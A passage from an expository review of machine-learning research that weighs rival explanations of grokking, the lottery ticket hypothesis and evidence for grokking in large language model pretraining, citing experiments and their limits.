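Kumar's account doesn't predict when the features will change. Lyu and colleagues proved a result about this for networks that start with weights s times their usual size and train with weak weight decay. At first, weight decay shrinks all the weights together. Their size falls as s·e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate, and their direction hardly changes. While the weights are still large, tiny changes in direction are enough to fit the training set, so training stays lazy. The weights are back to their usual size at

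t = (ln s) / λ

and from about then on, training has to change their direction and moves towards a solution with a small norm. The team proved that as s grows, the switch takes up an ever smaller share of the time before it. This would explain why test accuracy jumps instead of creeping up.

In one experiment, a simple model had to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5 per cent of its entries. The lazy solution puts a zero in every gap, while the solution with a small norm follows the table's pattern. For the settings used, the formula predicts a switch from the first to the second at about 230,000 steps. The test error dropped after roughly a million steps, about four times as many, but the formula is exact only in the limit of very large s.

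The theory also led to the new prediction that a network should generalise first and stop generalising later if the early bias suits a task and the late one doesn't. Lyu's team built such a task, and test accuracy reached 100 per cent before dropping to nearly 50 per cent, which is chance with two classes. They called this misgrokking. The result implies that lowering the norm helps only on tasks suited to small-norm solutions.

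### Rounding the gradient away

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why networks without weight decay often fail to grok. They traced the failure to the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Computers usually store numbers with 24 binary digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the right answer's logit leads a wrong one by more than about 16, adding the wrong answer's term no longer changes the total. When this happens to every wrong answer, the computer calculates a loss of exactly zero, and the right answer's logit stops receiving a gradient. Prieto's team call this softmax collapse.

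Networks drift towards collapse because larger logits keep lowering the loss even when every training answer is right. Prieto and colleagues argue that scaling up the logits, which changes none of the answers, delays generalisation at first and, if it leads to collapse, stops learning altogether. If this explanation is right, weight decay would help by shrinking the weights.

The team designed two remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

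s(x) = x + 1 if x is 0 or more, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative

With logits of 20 and 0, softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about two in a billion, while StableMax gives it about 4.5 per cent. Networks that had stayed at chance on addition modulo 113 grokked with StableMax without any regularisation, and their norm rose substantially.

The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights w:

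g − (w·g / w·w)·w

If the weights are 3 and 4 and the gradient is 1 and 2, then w·g is 11 and w·w is 25. The rule subtracts 11/25, or 0.44, times the weights from the gradient, which leaves −0.32 and 0.24. With this change there was no delay, and a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps.

Both remedies do more than reduce rounding errors. A small step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their norm, so under plain gradient descent ⊥Grad comes close to holding the norm fixed, which should also help according to *Omnigrok*. StableMax changes the loss function. The cleanest test keeps the softmax and changes only its numerical precision. When Prieto's team calculated it with 64 bits instead of the usual 32, collapse came later and test accuracy rose further before it stopped, while with 16 bits collapse came sooner. On the smallest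 training sets, even 64 bits made no difference. Rounding errors can therefore stop a network from grokking, but these runs don't establish that they cause the delay.

### Pope's runs

Pope got what looks like the opposite result. He removed weight decay and as much implicit regularisation as he could, by using a low learning rate, training on all the examples at every step and calculating the loss in 64-bit precision. His network memorised its modular arithmetic problems and did not generalise. A commenter objected that he had trained for only 30,000 steps, when a network without explicit regularisation might need a million or more. Pope replied that the network did generalise within 30,000 steps if he trained on batches of 50 or raised the learning rate to 0.07. His runs can't rule out very late generalisation, but they indicate that settings few people think of as regularisation can greatly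 change how long a network takes to generalise.

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) may have explained why precision seems to have opposite effects. They studied the sudden spikes in training loss that occur when networks train for a long time with Adam and no weight decay. Once the right answer's gradient rounds to zero, it no longer cancels the gradients for the wrong answers, so the last layer's weights drift in a common direction. The drift reinforces itself until the right answer loses its lead on some examples and its gradient returns. Adam takes larger steps when recent gradients have been tiny, so the next step is more than 40 times the usual size, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

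On modular division, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy, which reached 100 per cent after 500,000 steps. Calculating the loss with 64 bits removed the spikes. Higher precision may therefore remove an obstacle to grokking but, under Adam, also remove spikes that help it. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that rounding causes the spikes, but weaker evidence that the spikes cause the gains in accuracy.

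Pope also questioned whether grokking is as sudden as it looks. Researchers usually plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. In the million-step run on division, nearly all the improvement came after step 100,000. That stretch takes up only a sixth of a logarithmic axis from 1 to a million, but nine tenths of an ordinary one. Pope added that grokking can be truly rapid with weight decay. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' report that networks trained without weight decay eventually generalise perfectly, but with no sharp jump.

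### Predicting the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tried to turn the norm account into a forecast. They derived a delay proportional to

(1/r)·log(V_mem / V_post)

where r is the rate at which the training method shrinks the norm, V_mem the squared norm when the network has memorised the training set and V_post the squared norm once it generalises. Halving the weight decay should double the delay. Raising the ratio of the norms from 7.5 to 28.5, the range they measured, should lengthen it by only about two thirds. Over 293 runs, the delay followed the predicted dependence on weight decay, learning rate and norm ratio closely. At the moment of memorisation, they could forecast the remaining delay with an average error of about 35 per cent.

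*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) independently supports part of this law. On modular addition, the delay scaled with learning rate, momentum and weight decay almost exactly as Kim's theory predicted. Kim also argues that only part of the norm matters. The weights can move in some directions without changing any training answer, though answers to other questions change, and only weight decay pushes the weights in those directions. In a solvable linear model, Kim rescaled only the part of the weights lying in those directions, which left every training answer unchanged and shifted the delay by the predicted amount.

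A perfect fit would not settle which account is right, because *Omnigrok*, Lyu's theorem and both delay laws all predict a delay that scales as a logarithm divided by the strength of weight decay. They share this form because in all of them weight decay shrinks weights exponentially. The measurements support the idea that this shrinkage sets the delay in ordinary training with weight decay, but they don't show what happens inside the network when the delay ends. Kim explicitly excludes grokking without weight decay. Truong and colleagues go further and prove that, under their assumptions, no delay can occur unless the norm is higher at memorisation than afterwards. The networks that grokked without regularisation while their norms rose fall outside those assumptions, so they limit what the theorem can explain without refuting it.

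### Holding the norm fixed

One small group in Vietnam produced both the delay law over 293 runs and the most direct test of the norm. In that test, Truong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59 and began rescaling the weights once the networks had memorised the training set. The networks generalised at every norm tried, so no particular norm is required, but they took longer at higher norms. The test produced the formula already compared with double descent, e^(7.5·ρ), where ρ is the held norm relative to its usual value at grokking. The last column below uses this formula to extrapolate from the measured time at ρ = 1.

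| Held norm (ρ) | Median steps to generalise | Steps the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 1,300 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,600 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 38,700 |

The group's headline figure is that the norm changes the time by a factor of about 19. This is the measured factor between norms of 0.85 and 1.30, where the formula would give 29. Between 0.85 and 1.15, the measured factor is 9.0, close to the formula's 9.5. The exponential law therefore doesn't hold over the whole range that the headline covers. The paper also describes a 30-fold range of times for a finer series of norms from 0.85 to 1.25, which is harder to accept because the exponent fitted to that series implies only about 21-fold.

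At the highest norm, no network generalised within 20,000 steps. The group had earlier stopped at that point and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. With 30,000 steps, most of the networks generalised.

Several controls make the main result more convincing. Rescaling the weights to the usual norm at every step caused no delay, so the rescaling itself doesn't explain the slow runs. Changing the norm once and then releasing it had little effect, because training soon returned it to its usual value. Weight decay alone could not reproduce the slow runs, since it only lowers the norm. The speed-up at low norms is less informative, because stronger weight decay has the same effect.

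*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal relationship between weight norm and delay unclear. As Truong and colleagues summarise it, the paper gives the main role to the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the norm. The effective learning rate is unlikely to explain Truong and colleagues' own results. Going from their lowest norm to their highest makes each step about a third smaller relative to the weights, and even an eightfold change in the learning rate changed the time to generalise by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

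The result is less general than the paper's title, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, suggests. In a small transformer without layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals between layers, the delay grew about twice as steeply with ρ. With layer normalisation, no single norm had much control over the delay. On sparse parity, where a network must work out whether a few relevant digits contain an odd number of ones, high norms caused no more delay than weak weight decay did. Kim measured networks whose norm was free to change, so those measurements don't replicate the clamp experiment. An independent repeat of that experiment would add more evidence than another fit by the same group.

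### A delay without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each example has one core feature that always gives the right answer, though its size ε is small, and many irrelevant features that are pure noise. The model predicts

u·v·(core feature) + w·(irrelevant features)

where u and v are single weights and w is a list of weights. The weights in w adapt quickly and use accidents in the noise to fit the training set. The product u·v grows slowly, because the core feature is faint and each of the two weights gets a gradient proportional to the other. Test accuracy stays low until the core feature outweighs the noise. With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, the model grokked without any weight decay.

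Weight decay and the size of the starting weights have the opposite of their familiar effects here. When ε was 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 stopped the model from ever reaching 95 per cent test accuracy, because it kept u and v from growing. Smaller starting values of u and v lengthen the delay, whereas in *Omnigrok* larger starting weights do. The model can't show how a transformer discovers a useful feature, since Gning and Dohmatob built the feature in. But it is a counterexample to any claim that weight decay or a large starting norm causes every case of grokking.

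### Rivals and partial causes

Two explanations of grokking are rivals if they predict different results for the same experiment. Each describes part of the cause if the quantity named in one affects grokking through the quantity named in the other. To find out which is the case, an experimenter can hold the later quantity fixed and change the earlier one. If the earlier quantity works only through the later one, changing it will then have no effect on grokking.

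Kumar and colleagues came close to doing this. In a two-layer network, doubling all the weights roughly quadruples the output. When they varied the starting weights and the multiplier α, the final test loss and how far the weights moved relative to their starting size depended mainly on α times the square of the starting weights' scale. The norm therefore seems to work through the scale of the output. The clamp experiment fits this, because the norm lost most of its effect once layer normalisation kept it from setting that scale.

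Many of the seemingly rival explanations then describe steps in one causal chain. Weight decay lowers the norm, which reduces the scale of the output, and the network can then no longer fit the data without changing its features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes weight decay as triggering or accelerating the move from lazy to rich training. Circuit efficiency may explain which features replace the old ones. Rounding errors are different because they can stop training before the chain is complete.

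Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to networks scaling up their logits, but this can't cause every delay. They note that scaling up the logits can't keep lowering a squared-error loss, because the logits soon overshoot their targets. Kumar's network used that loss and still generalised late. Kumar's example is also limited, since Prieto's team found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise in such settings without regularisation.

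The accounts predict the following when an experimenter changes one thing:

| Supposed cause | Hold the norm low | Start with larger weights | Calculate the loss more precisely | Remove weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Little or no delay | Longer delay | No change | No generalisation from a large norm unless something else lowers it |
| Fixed features that change late | Shorter delay, if the output's scale also falls | Longer delay, unless a smaller multiplier compensates | No change | Grokking is still possible |
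| Early and late biases | Earlier switch | Delay grows with the logarithm of the scale | No change | Gradual generalisation without a sharp jump |
| Logit scaling and rounding errors | Shorter delay, because logits can't keep growing | Earlier collapse | Learning continues for longer | Learning often stops before the network generalises |

Many of the experiments changed the norm or the starting weights, but the rival accounts predict nearly the same results for those changes. Removing weight decay distinguishes the accounts better, and it has provided the strongest evidence against the claim that the norm must fall. A more informative version of the clamp experiment would hold the norm at several values and adjust the output multiplier each time to keep the output's scale the same. If the delay were then the same at every norm, the norm would affect it only through the output's scale. If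 the delay still grew exponentially, the norm would have a separate effect that Kumar's account leaves out.

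## Ask what can be built on the explanation, as with lottery tickets

If a network needs only a tenth of its weights to learn, and those weights (the "lottery ticket") are there from the start, engineers should be able to skip training the rest. They have spent years trying to do this, which makes lottery tickets a good case for asking what people can build on an explanation.

### Train, prune, reset and retrain

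Frankle and Carbin find a ticket in four steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that have ended up closest to zero. The record of which weights stay and which go is called a mask.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved values and train the smaller network by itself.

Pruning gradually works better than pruning all at once. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, 21 per cent are left after seven rounds and 3.5 per cent after fifteen. Every round needs a full training run.

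Their first test used a network with 266,000 weights that recognises the handwritten digits of MNIST. A ticket with 21 per cent of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. Tickets matched the full network's accuracy until only about 3.6 per cent of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin kept the 21 per cent mask but drew new random starting values, the network took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, tickets from three small networks learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were up to 3.5 points more accurate.

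Frankle and Carbin found that the surviving weights moved further during training than the others did, so they hadn't simply started close to their final values.

The starting values don't always matter. Another team had reported that pruned networks train well from new random values, and Frankle and Carbin confirmed this for VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, as long as at least a fifth of the weights remained. With only 1.5 per cent left, the network trained well only from its original values. Even with those values, the method found tickets in VGG-19 only if the learning rate started very low and rose slowly.

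### From tickets to a theory of training

If ordinary training works by finding and training a ticket, as Frankle and Carbin conjectured, large networks may learn well because they contain more candidate tickets. For example, a network with 20 weights has 184,756 different subsets of 10 weights, while a network with 40 has about 848 million.

The experiments do not establish this conjecture. If five members of a team of ten could have done a job by themselves, the other five may still have contributed. Counting candidates does not help much either, because they overlap so heavily that their number is a poor guide to the chance that one of them is good. To test the conjecture, someone would have to change how many tickets a network contains while keeping its size fixed, and nobody knows how to count tickets.

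### Larger networks need a later starting point

The procedure failed on standard versions of larger image networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the subnetworks it produced were no more accurate than randomly pruned ones. They got it to work by rewinding the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

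To find out why this helps, they copied a network partway through training and trained the two copies to the end, showing them the data in different random orders. They then tested the networks that lie on the straight line between the two results:

W(α) = α·W₁ + (1 − α)·W₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the final weights of the two copies, and α runs from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average of the errors at its two ends. If both copies have 8 per cent error and the error peaks at 60 per cent between them, the barrier is 52 points. Two networks with practically no barrier between them are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if the barrier between its copies was below 2 points, because the order of the data then no longer affects which region of solutions training reaches.

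| Network | Accuracy lost by the pruned network when rewound to the start | When the full network becomes stable | When the pruned network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.1 points | At the start | At the start |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 3.2 points | 3% into training | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 2.8 points | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 2.4 points | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 2.4 points | 16% | 3.5% |

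At these levels of pruning, the subnetworks began to match the full network's accuracy at about the point where they became stable. This regularity is useful because it separates the cases where the procedure works from those where it doesn't. But it is a correlation, and the experiments don't explain why stability should matter.

Rewinding made the procedure work again, but it changed the claim. A network that has trained for 500 steps no longer has random weights, so Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these subnetworks winning tickets. Frankle's doctoral thesis claims only that trainable subnetworks exist from an early point in training. Schaffner would allow this correction, and it came with new results on networks other than those that led to the original hypothesis. But it weakens the idea of a lottery, because the draw in that lottery happens before training starts.

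### Pruning before training

To reduce the computation used in training, engineers need to identify the right weights without first training the full network. Several teams proposed ways to score weights before training begins. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient and keeps the weights whose products have the largest absolute values. GraSP tries to keep the weights that help gradients flow through the network.

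In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) compared these methods with ordinary pruning after training. On VGG-16, the best of them could remove 59 per cent of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for random pruning and 93 per cent for pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of these methods could remove more weights than random pruning without losing accuracy.

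The team then shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but different ones. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new starting values didn't reduce accuracy either. The methods were therefore useful only for deciding how much to prune each layer, although their inventors had designed them to pick out individual weights. GraSP did just as well when the team kept the weights it ranked worst.

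The same two changes do harm a network pruned after training. When Frankle and colleagues applied the methods later in training, accuracy improved and shuffling began to hurt, so the difficulty lies in pruning at the start. But the wait needed is discouragingly long. On ResNet-20, deleting the smallest weights worked as well as a ticket rewound to step 1,000 only if they waited until step 25,000, about 40 per cent of the way through training.

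### What a ticket's mask contains

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, offer a reason why tickets train well. They compared each retrained ticket with the pruned network that supplied its mask. For ResNet-50, the ticket's weights were a distance of 39 from the pruned network's, compared with 216 for networks with the same mask but new random starting values. There was no loss barrier on the line between the ticket and the pruned network. The two gave different predictions for about 9 per cent of the test images, compared with 16 per cent for networks trained and pruned independently.

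The ResNet-50 ticket had started from weights about six epochs into training, which accounts for some of the closeness. But a small MNIST network showed the same pattern when its weights were reset to their initial values. Evci and colleagues conclude that a ticket succeeds by relearning the solution it was pruned from. This limits the benefit of averaging the predictions of several tickets. Averaging usually raises accuracy because networks make different mistakes, but with five tickets it added only 0.5 points, compared with 2.9 for five networks with the same mask and random starting values.

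This undermines the conjecture, because if the mask is a record of where training ended up, a ticket's success is no evidence that the full network got there by searching for tickets. *No Free Prune*, a 2024 paper on the limits of pruning before training, makes the related claim that a theory of why such pruning is hard must also explain how tickets can exist without anyone being able to find them efficiently.

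Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tried to move a mask to a network with different starting weights. They suspected that such transfers normally fail because the two networks' neurons are in a different order. For example, a network might have two hidden neurons, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. The network adds them, so it outputs the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output, but it changes the incoming weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. Averaging the two versions gives incoming weights of zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero. A mask made for the first version would delete the wrong weights in the second.

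Adnan's team trained two full networks, matched the neurons that responded most similarly to the same images, and rearranged the first network's mask to suit the second. With 90 per cent of the weights removed from a ResNet-20, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Network | Average accuracy | Accuracy of five networks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Rearranged mask, new starting weights | 89.4% | 91.8% |
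| Unchanged mask, new starting weights | 88.7% | 91.1% |

Rearranging the mask recovered a little over a quarter of the lost accuracy. It recovered more in wider networks, where the matching is more exact, which supports the idea that misalignment causes the loss. A considerable gap remained on ImageNet. The method also needs a second fully trained network and some rewinding, so it takes more compute than ordinary training. Adnan and colleagues say that they wanted to understand tickets, not to save computation.

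Work from 2026 suggests that starting values matter more in some kinds of network than in others. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studies networks that learn a range of plausible values for each weight. In two common image networks, drawing new starting values or shuffling the mask within layers gave about the same accuracy as the ticket, but in a small vision transformer the ticket had a clearer advantage. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) looks for the beginnings of features in the starting weights of very small networks. Of the places where a feature eventually formed, 69 per cent were one defect away from it at the start in a ticket, compared with 55 per cent in a randomly pruned network. Luck at the start does seem to play some part, at least in toy networks, but researchers still had to train the network to find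 out which places had been lucky.

### Tickets as an explanation of other puzzles

Frankle and Carbin suggested that larger networks might contain simpler representations. This leads to an informal explanation of double descent, in which a network beyond the interpolation threshold contains many tickets that fit the data, and training can settle on a simple one. A similar explanation for sudden changes in training is that a good ticket strengthens unnoticed until its output outweighs that of the other weights. Such extensions have had a mixed reception, and *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum post that reviews four earlier posts on tickets, warns that the subject has been contentious.

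The lottery-ticket account of double descent is close to relabelling. Belkin's team had already pointed to the wider choice of functions in larger models, and calling these functions tickets doesn't help us count them or predict where the peak will be. Linear regression is also a counterexample to the general claim, because its error falls a second time even though its minimum-norm solution normally gives some weight to every feature.

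The story about sudden changes resembles the account of competing circuits in grokking, with "ticket" in place of "general circuit". But it adds one testable claim, that the general circuit's weights had favourable starting values.

### Grokked tickets

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) make the most thorough attempt to connect the two puzzles. They trained a small network on addition modulo 67 until it grokked, deleted the 60 per cent of its weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. The test accuracy of this "grokked ticket" rose almost together with its training accuracy. The delay between the two also shrank in a transformer and on several other tasks, including MNIST.

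A ticket has fewer weights than the full network and a smaller norm, and either might have removed the delay, so Minegishi and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they scaled down all the starting weights of a full network until its norm equalled the ticket's. This network generalised much later than the ticket, which is evidence against explaining the delay by the starting norm, although the norm could change during training. In the second, they used SNIP, GraSP and similar methods to prune networks to the ticket's size before training. These networks did worse than the full network, and some did worse than randomly pruned ones.

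After ruling out norm and size, the team concluded that the ticket's "good structure" must be responsible. But this term covers everything except norm and size, so we learn little about the cause by eliminating those two. The second control is also weaker than it looks, because its pruning methods in effect choose only how much to remove from each layer. Shuffling the grokked ticket's own mask within each layer would be a stricter test, since it would keep those proportions and change only which weights survive.

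The team partly described the structure. The weights of individual neurons in the grokked ticket formed regular waves by epoch 2,000, while those in the full network were still irregular then and had become regular by epoch 30,000. One would expect such waves in a network that adds by rotation, the mechanism Nanda's team found. The ticket also generalised fully without weight decay when 81 per cent of the weights were removed. Minegishi and colleagues infer that weight decay helps a network find the structure and is unnecessary afterwards.

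Part of the improvement comes from how the team measures delay, which is the time to generalise divided by the time to fit the training set. Heavier pruning slows the fitting, and that lowers the ratio even if the network generalises no sooner. But the ticket also generalised sooner in absolute terms.

The larger difficulty is that the ticket comes from a network that has already grokked. Tickets taken before about epoch 25,000 did not generalise fully, and their final accuracy followed the test accuracy of the full network at the time of pruning. The mask evidently carries over something the network learned while grokking. The ticket's faster generalisation suggests that the original network spent most of the time before it generalised finding what the mask preserves, but it doesn't explain how the network found it or why that took as long as it did.

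The result is still informative, because it locates the delay in finding which weights to use. But it is also consistent with most other accounts of grokking. For instance, if the general circuit is efficient but slow to form, a mask that keeps its weights and deletes many of those used for memorising should help it form faster. To test the ticket account specifically, researchers could keep the grokked mask and draw new starting values. If the delay stayed short, the pattern of connections would be enough without lucky starting values.

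Minegishi and colleagues also compared masks taken 2,000 epochs apart, using the Jaccard distance:

1 − (weights kept by both masks) / (weights kept by either)

If one mask keeps weights 1 to 4 and the next keeps 3 to 6, they share two of six weights, so the distance is 0.67. The masks changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was also rising fastest. The team takes this as evidence that changes in structure drive generalisation. But the two changes could equally have a common cause, and a measure that moves together with test accuracy can't be used to predict the rise in advance.

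In their last experiment, they started from a network that had memorised the training set, froze its weights and used gradient descent only to choose which ones to switch off. Test accuracy reached 92 per cent after 2,000 epochs, so a network that has only memorised contains a subnetwork that generalises fairly well. Choosing whether to switch off each of tens of thousands of weights is also a form of training, so this is less surprising than it sounds. Ordinary training with weight decay did better from the same starting point, reaching 100 per cent after 1,400 epochs.

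### What lasted

Jonathan Frankle no longer recommends working on lottery tickets. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Embracing empiricism*, he said he had seen no real alternative to the original procedure, which takes a dozen or more training runs, and that the faster methods give worse results. Even if finding a ticket took no compute, the ticket would be hard to exploit, because current chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and run little faster when scattered entries are zero. He tells people who send him papers on finding tickets to work on something more relevant: "It was an interesting paper for 2018, but it's 2026 now." He thinks the work's lasting influence was to help make careful experiments respectable in a field where people had wanted theorems.

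Frankle and colleagues report that rewinding compressed trained networks as well as or better than the standard methods of the time. However, Evci and colleagues cite a later result that pruned networks do even better if they keep their trained weights and only the learning rate schedule is restarted, a method that doesn't use lottery tickets.

Linear mode connectivity has proved more durable. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Frankle's team with the term and lists several uses. One is federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a network on their own data and a server averages the weights. Averaging two networks gives the midpoint of the line between them, so it works only if there is no high barrier there. Researchers also use the barrier to check whether learning tasks one after another leads to the same kind of solution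 as learning them together, and whether two networks get their answers in the same way. They need to be careful, because a barrier can separate two networks that compute exactly the same function, as in the example of the swapped neurons. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), for instance, studies when different weights make a transformer's attention layers compute the same function.

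### When a failed application counts against an explanation

Geologists can explain earthquakes by the movement of plates, but they can't prevent earthquakes or predict the day one will strike. An explanation can be right and still have little practical use, so a failed application counts against it only if it implied that the application would work. Lottery tickets don't run faster on computer chips, but that is no evidence against any theory of training, because chip design has no bearing on how networks learn.

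The failure to find tickets before training is only slightly stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Tickets can exist without being easy to find, just as a safe has a combination even if the quickest way to find it is to try them all. The hypothesis is that tickets exist, and Frankle and Carbin only hoped that people would find a way to identify them that takes little computation. For the same reason, the failures on larger networks leave the hypothesis without evidence there, but they do not prove that those networks contain no tickets at the start.

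The conjecture about training looks weaker because people learned why the applications failed. If a subnetwork were trainable because of its good starting values, those values should have been enough in ResNet-50 as well as in LeNet, and a ticket should not need a mask that encodes the finished solution. This evidence came from the control experiments, and an engineer who noted only that the methods did not save money would have missed it.

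A method can also work even though the explanation behind it is wrong. Nineteenth-century engineers built sewers to rid cities of foul air, which many people blamed for cholera. The sewers helped, but they did so by keeping sewage out of the drinking water. Similarly, the pruning method GraSP usually beats random pruning, but it works equally well when it does the opposite of what its theory recommends. Before crediting an explanation for a method's success, one should remove the part that the explanation implies is essential and see whether the method still works.

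By that standard, linear mode connectivity does not count in the conjecture's favour. Frankle's team developed it while studying tickets, but it would be just as useful if training did not search for tickets. Lakatos would still count it in favour of the research programme, because the programme led to something new even though its most ambitious claim remains unsupported.

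## Test the explanation on large models

Most research on grokking uses small networks that learn tables of arithmetic. The language models people use every day have billions of weights and learn from text. An explanation that works for the small networks may not matter for large models, either because large models work differently or because the puzzle never occurs in them.

### Puzzles that practitioners rarely meet

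Jeffares and van der Schaar describe double descent, grokking and lottery tickets as edge cases, meaning findings that contradict researchers' expectations but rarely appear in practical training. By June 2025, the papers that introduced the three puzzles had 7,272 citations between them, and 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's largest conferences, named at least one of the puzzles. Jeffares and van der Schaar suspect that much of this work solves problems that don't arise in practice.

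Jeffares and van der Schaar's evidence that these puzzles are rare in practice is strongest for grokking. Attempts to observe it in realistic tasks have failed, the delay shrinks as the training set grows, and researchers have usually had to start from greatly enlarged weights to produce it on data other than arithmetic. Double descent is generally missing from studies of how language models and image-recognition transformers improve with size. But Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that lottery tickets probably exist in many networks. They object that the tickets are impractical to find, which doesn't make them rare.

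They don't conclude that people should stop studying the puzzles. They distinguish narrow hypotheses from broad theories. A narrow hypothesis fits one puzzle in the setting where researchers found it, and their prime-number parody is the extreme case. A broad theory covers matters such as how error depends on model size, and a puzzle can test it even if no engineer ever meets that puzzle. Suppose a company's test error has begun to rise as its models grow. The textbook U-shaped curve implies a larger model would waste money, whereas double descent suggests it might pay off. The puzzles are also cheap to study, which matters to researchers who can't afford to train large models.

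Jeffares and van der Schaar answer three objections. The first is that curiosity is reason enough for research. They reply that few people in deep learning work from curiosity alone, and cite a study that found real-world application named as a value in over half of machine learning papers. The second is that researchers already know all this. They reply that published work seldom reflects it. The third is that nobody can foresee which explanations will prove useful. They grant that estimates of usefulness are noisy but deny that they are random, since funders and researchers choose between projects all the time.

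That reply is weaker than it looks because, by their own account, much of the practical value of this research was a by-product. For example, linear mode connectivity came out of work on lottery tickets, but anyone ranking those projects by expected usefulness would probably have put faster training first. It is easier to judge in advance whether an explanation predicts anything outside the setting it came from, which is also on Jeffares and van der Schaar's checklist for researchers.

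The evidence that grokking is rare is also incomplete. If a language model's smooth loss curve combines many small jumps, as Michaud's team proposed, the model could learn individual skills late without ever showing the familiar grokking curve.

### Looking for grokking in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for such local delays in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. They compared ten saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, taken roughly 120,000 steps apart during pretraining.

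Pretraining has no equivalent of the two halves of an arithmetic table, because the model reads most of its text only once and its users care about tasks other than predicting more of the same text. Li and colleagues therefore counted a training passage as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. They tracked generalisation with benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, and discarded the 10% of questions that the model was most likely to have seen in training.

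They found no grokking across the model as a whole. It memorised different passages at different times, and its benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after it had memorised many of them. It had to memorise more passages before its scores improved steadily in mathematics and code than in the other two subjects.

They then grouped the passages by when the model memorised them and the questions by when it began to answer them reliably, and matched groups with similar content. In the four pairs of mathematics groups they present, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later.

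Sorting produces part of this pattern. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, and we pick the 31 or so who got tails on the sixth toss and heads on the last four. This group's share of heads jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at the seventh toss, though the coins did not change. Similarly, if we group questions because the model answers them reliably from a certain checkpoint onwards, their accuracy must jump there. Sorting does not explain why the questions come after the passages or why the delay grows, so those two findings are the evidence for local grokking.

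Li and colleagues also use "memorised" in a weaker sense than the arithmetic studies did. For chemistry, they tried loss thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, whereas the networks that Power's team trained got nearly every training answer right. The loss on a passage may also level off before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model must then be combining things it learned elsewhere, which earlier researchers might have called generalisation. So they found that a low loss on some text came before success on related questions, which is not grokking in the original sense. One would also expect that order if the questions are simply harder.

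They also proposed a way to monitor generalisation without a test set. For each passage, they listed the experts that the router chose in each layer. After memorisation, the lists for passages on the same subject grew more alike, while those for mathematics and code did not grow more like each other. Both this similarity and a measure of how smooth the routing is from layer to layer correlated with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations above 0.92 for every subject.

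These figures rest on very few checkpoints. The rank correlations are exactly what four to six points with a single tie would give. For chemistry, training loss had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, as strong as that of either routing measure, but the direction is absurd because higher loss went with better answers. With so few checkpoints, almost any quantity that drifts steadily will correlate with accuracy.

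### Grammar that arrives late

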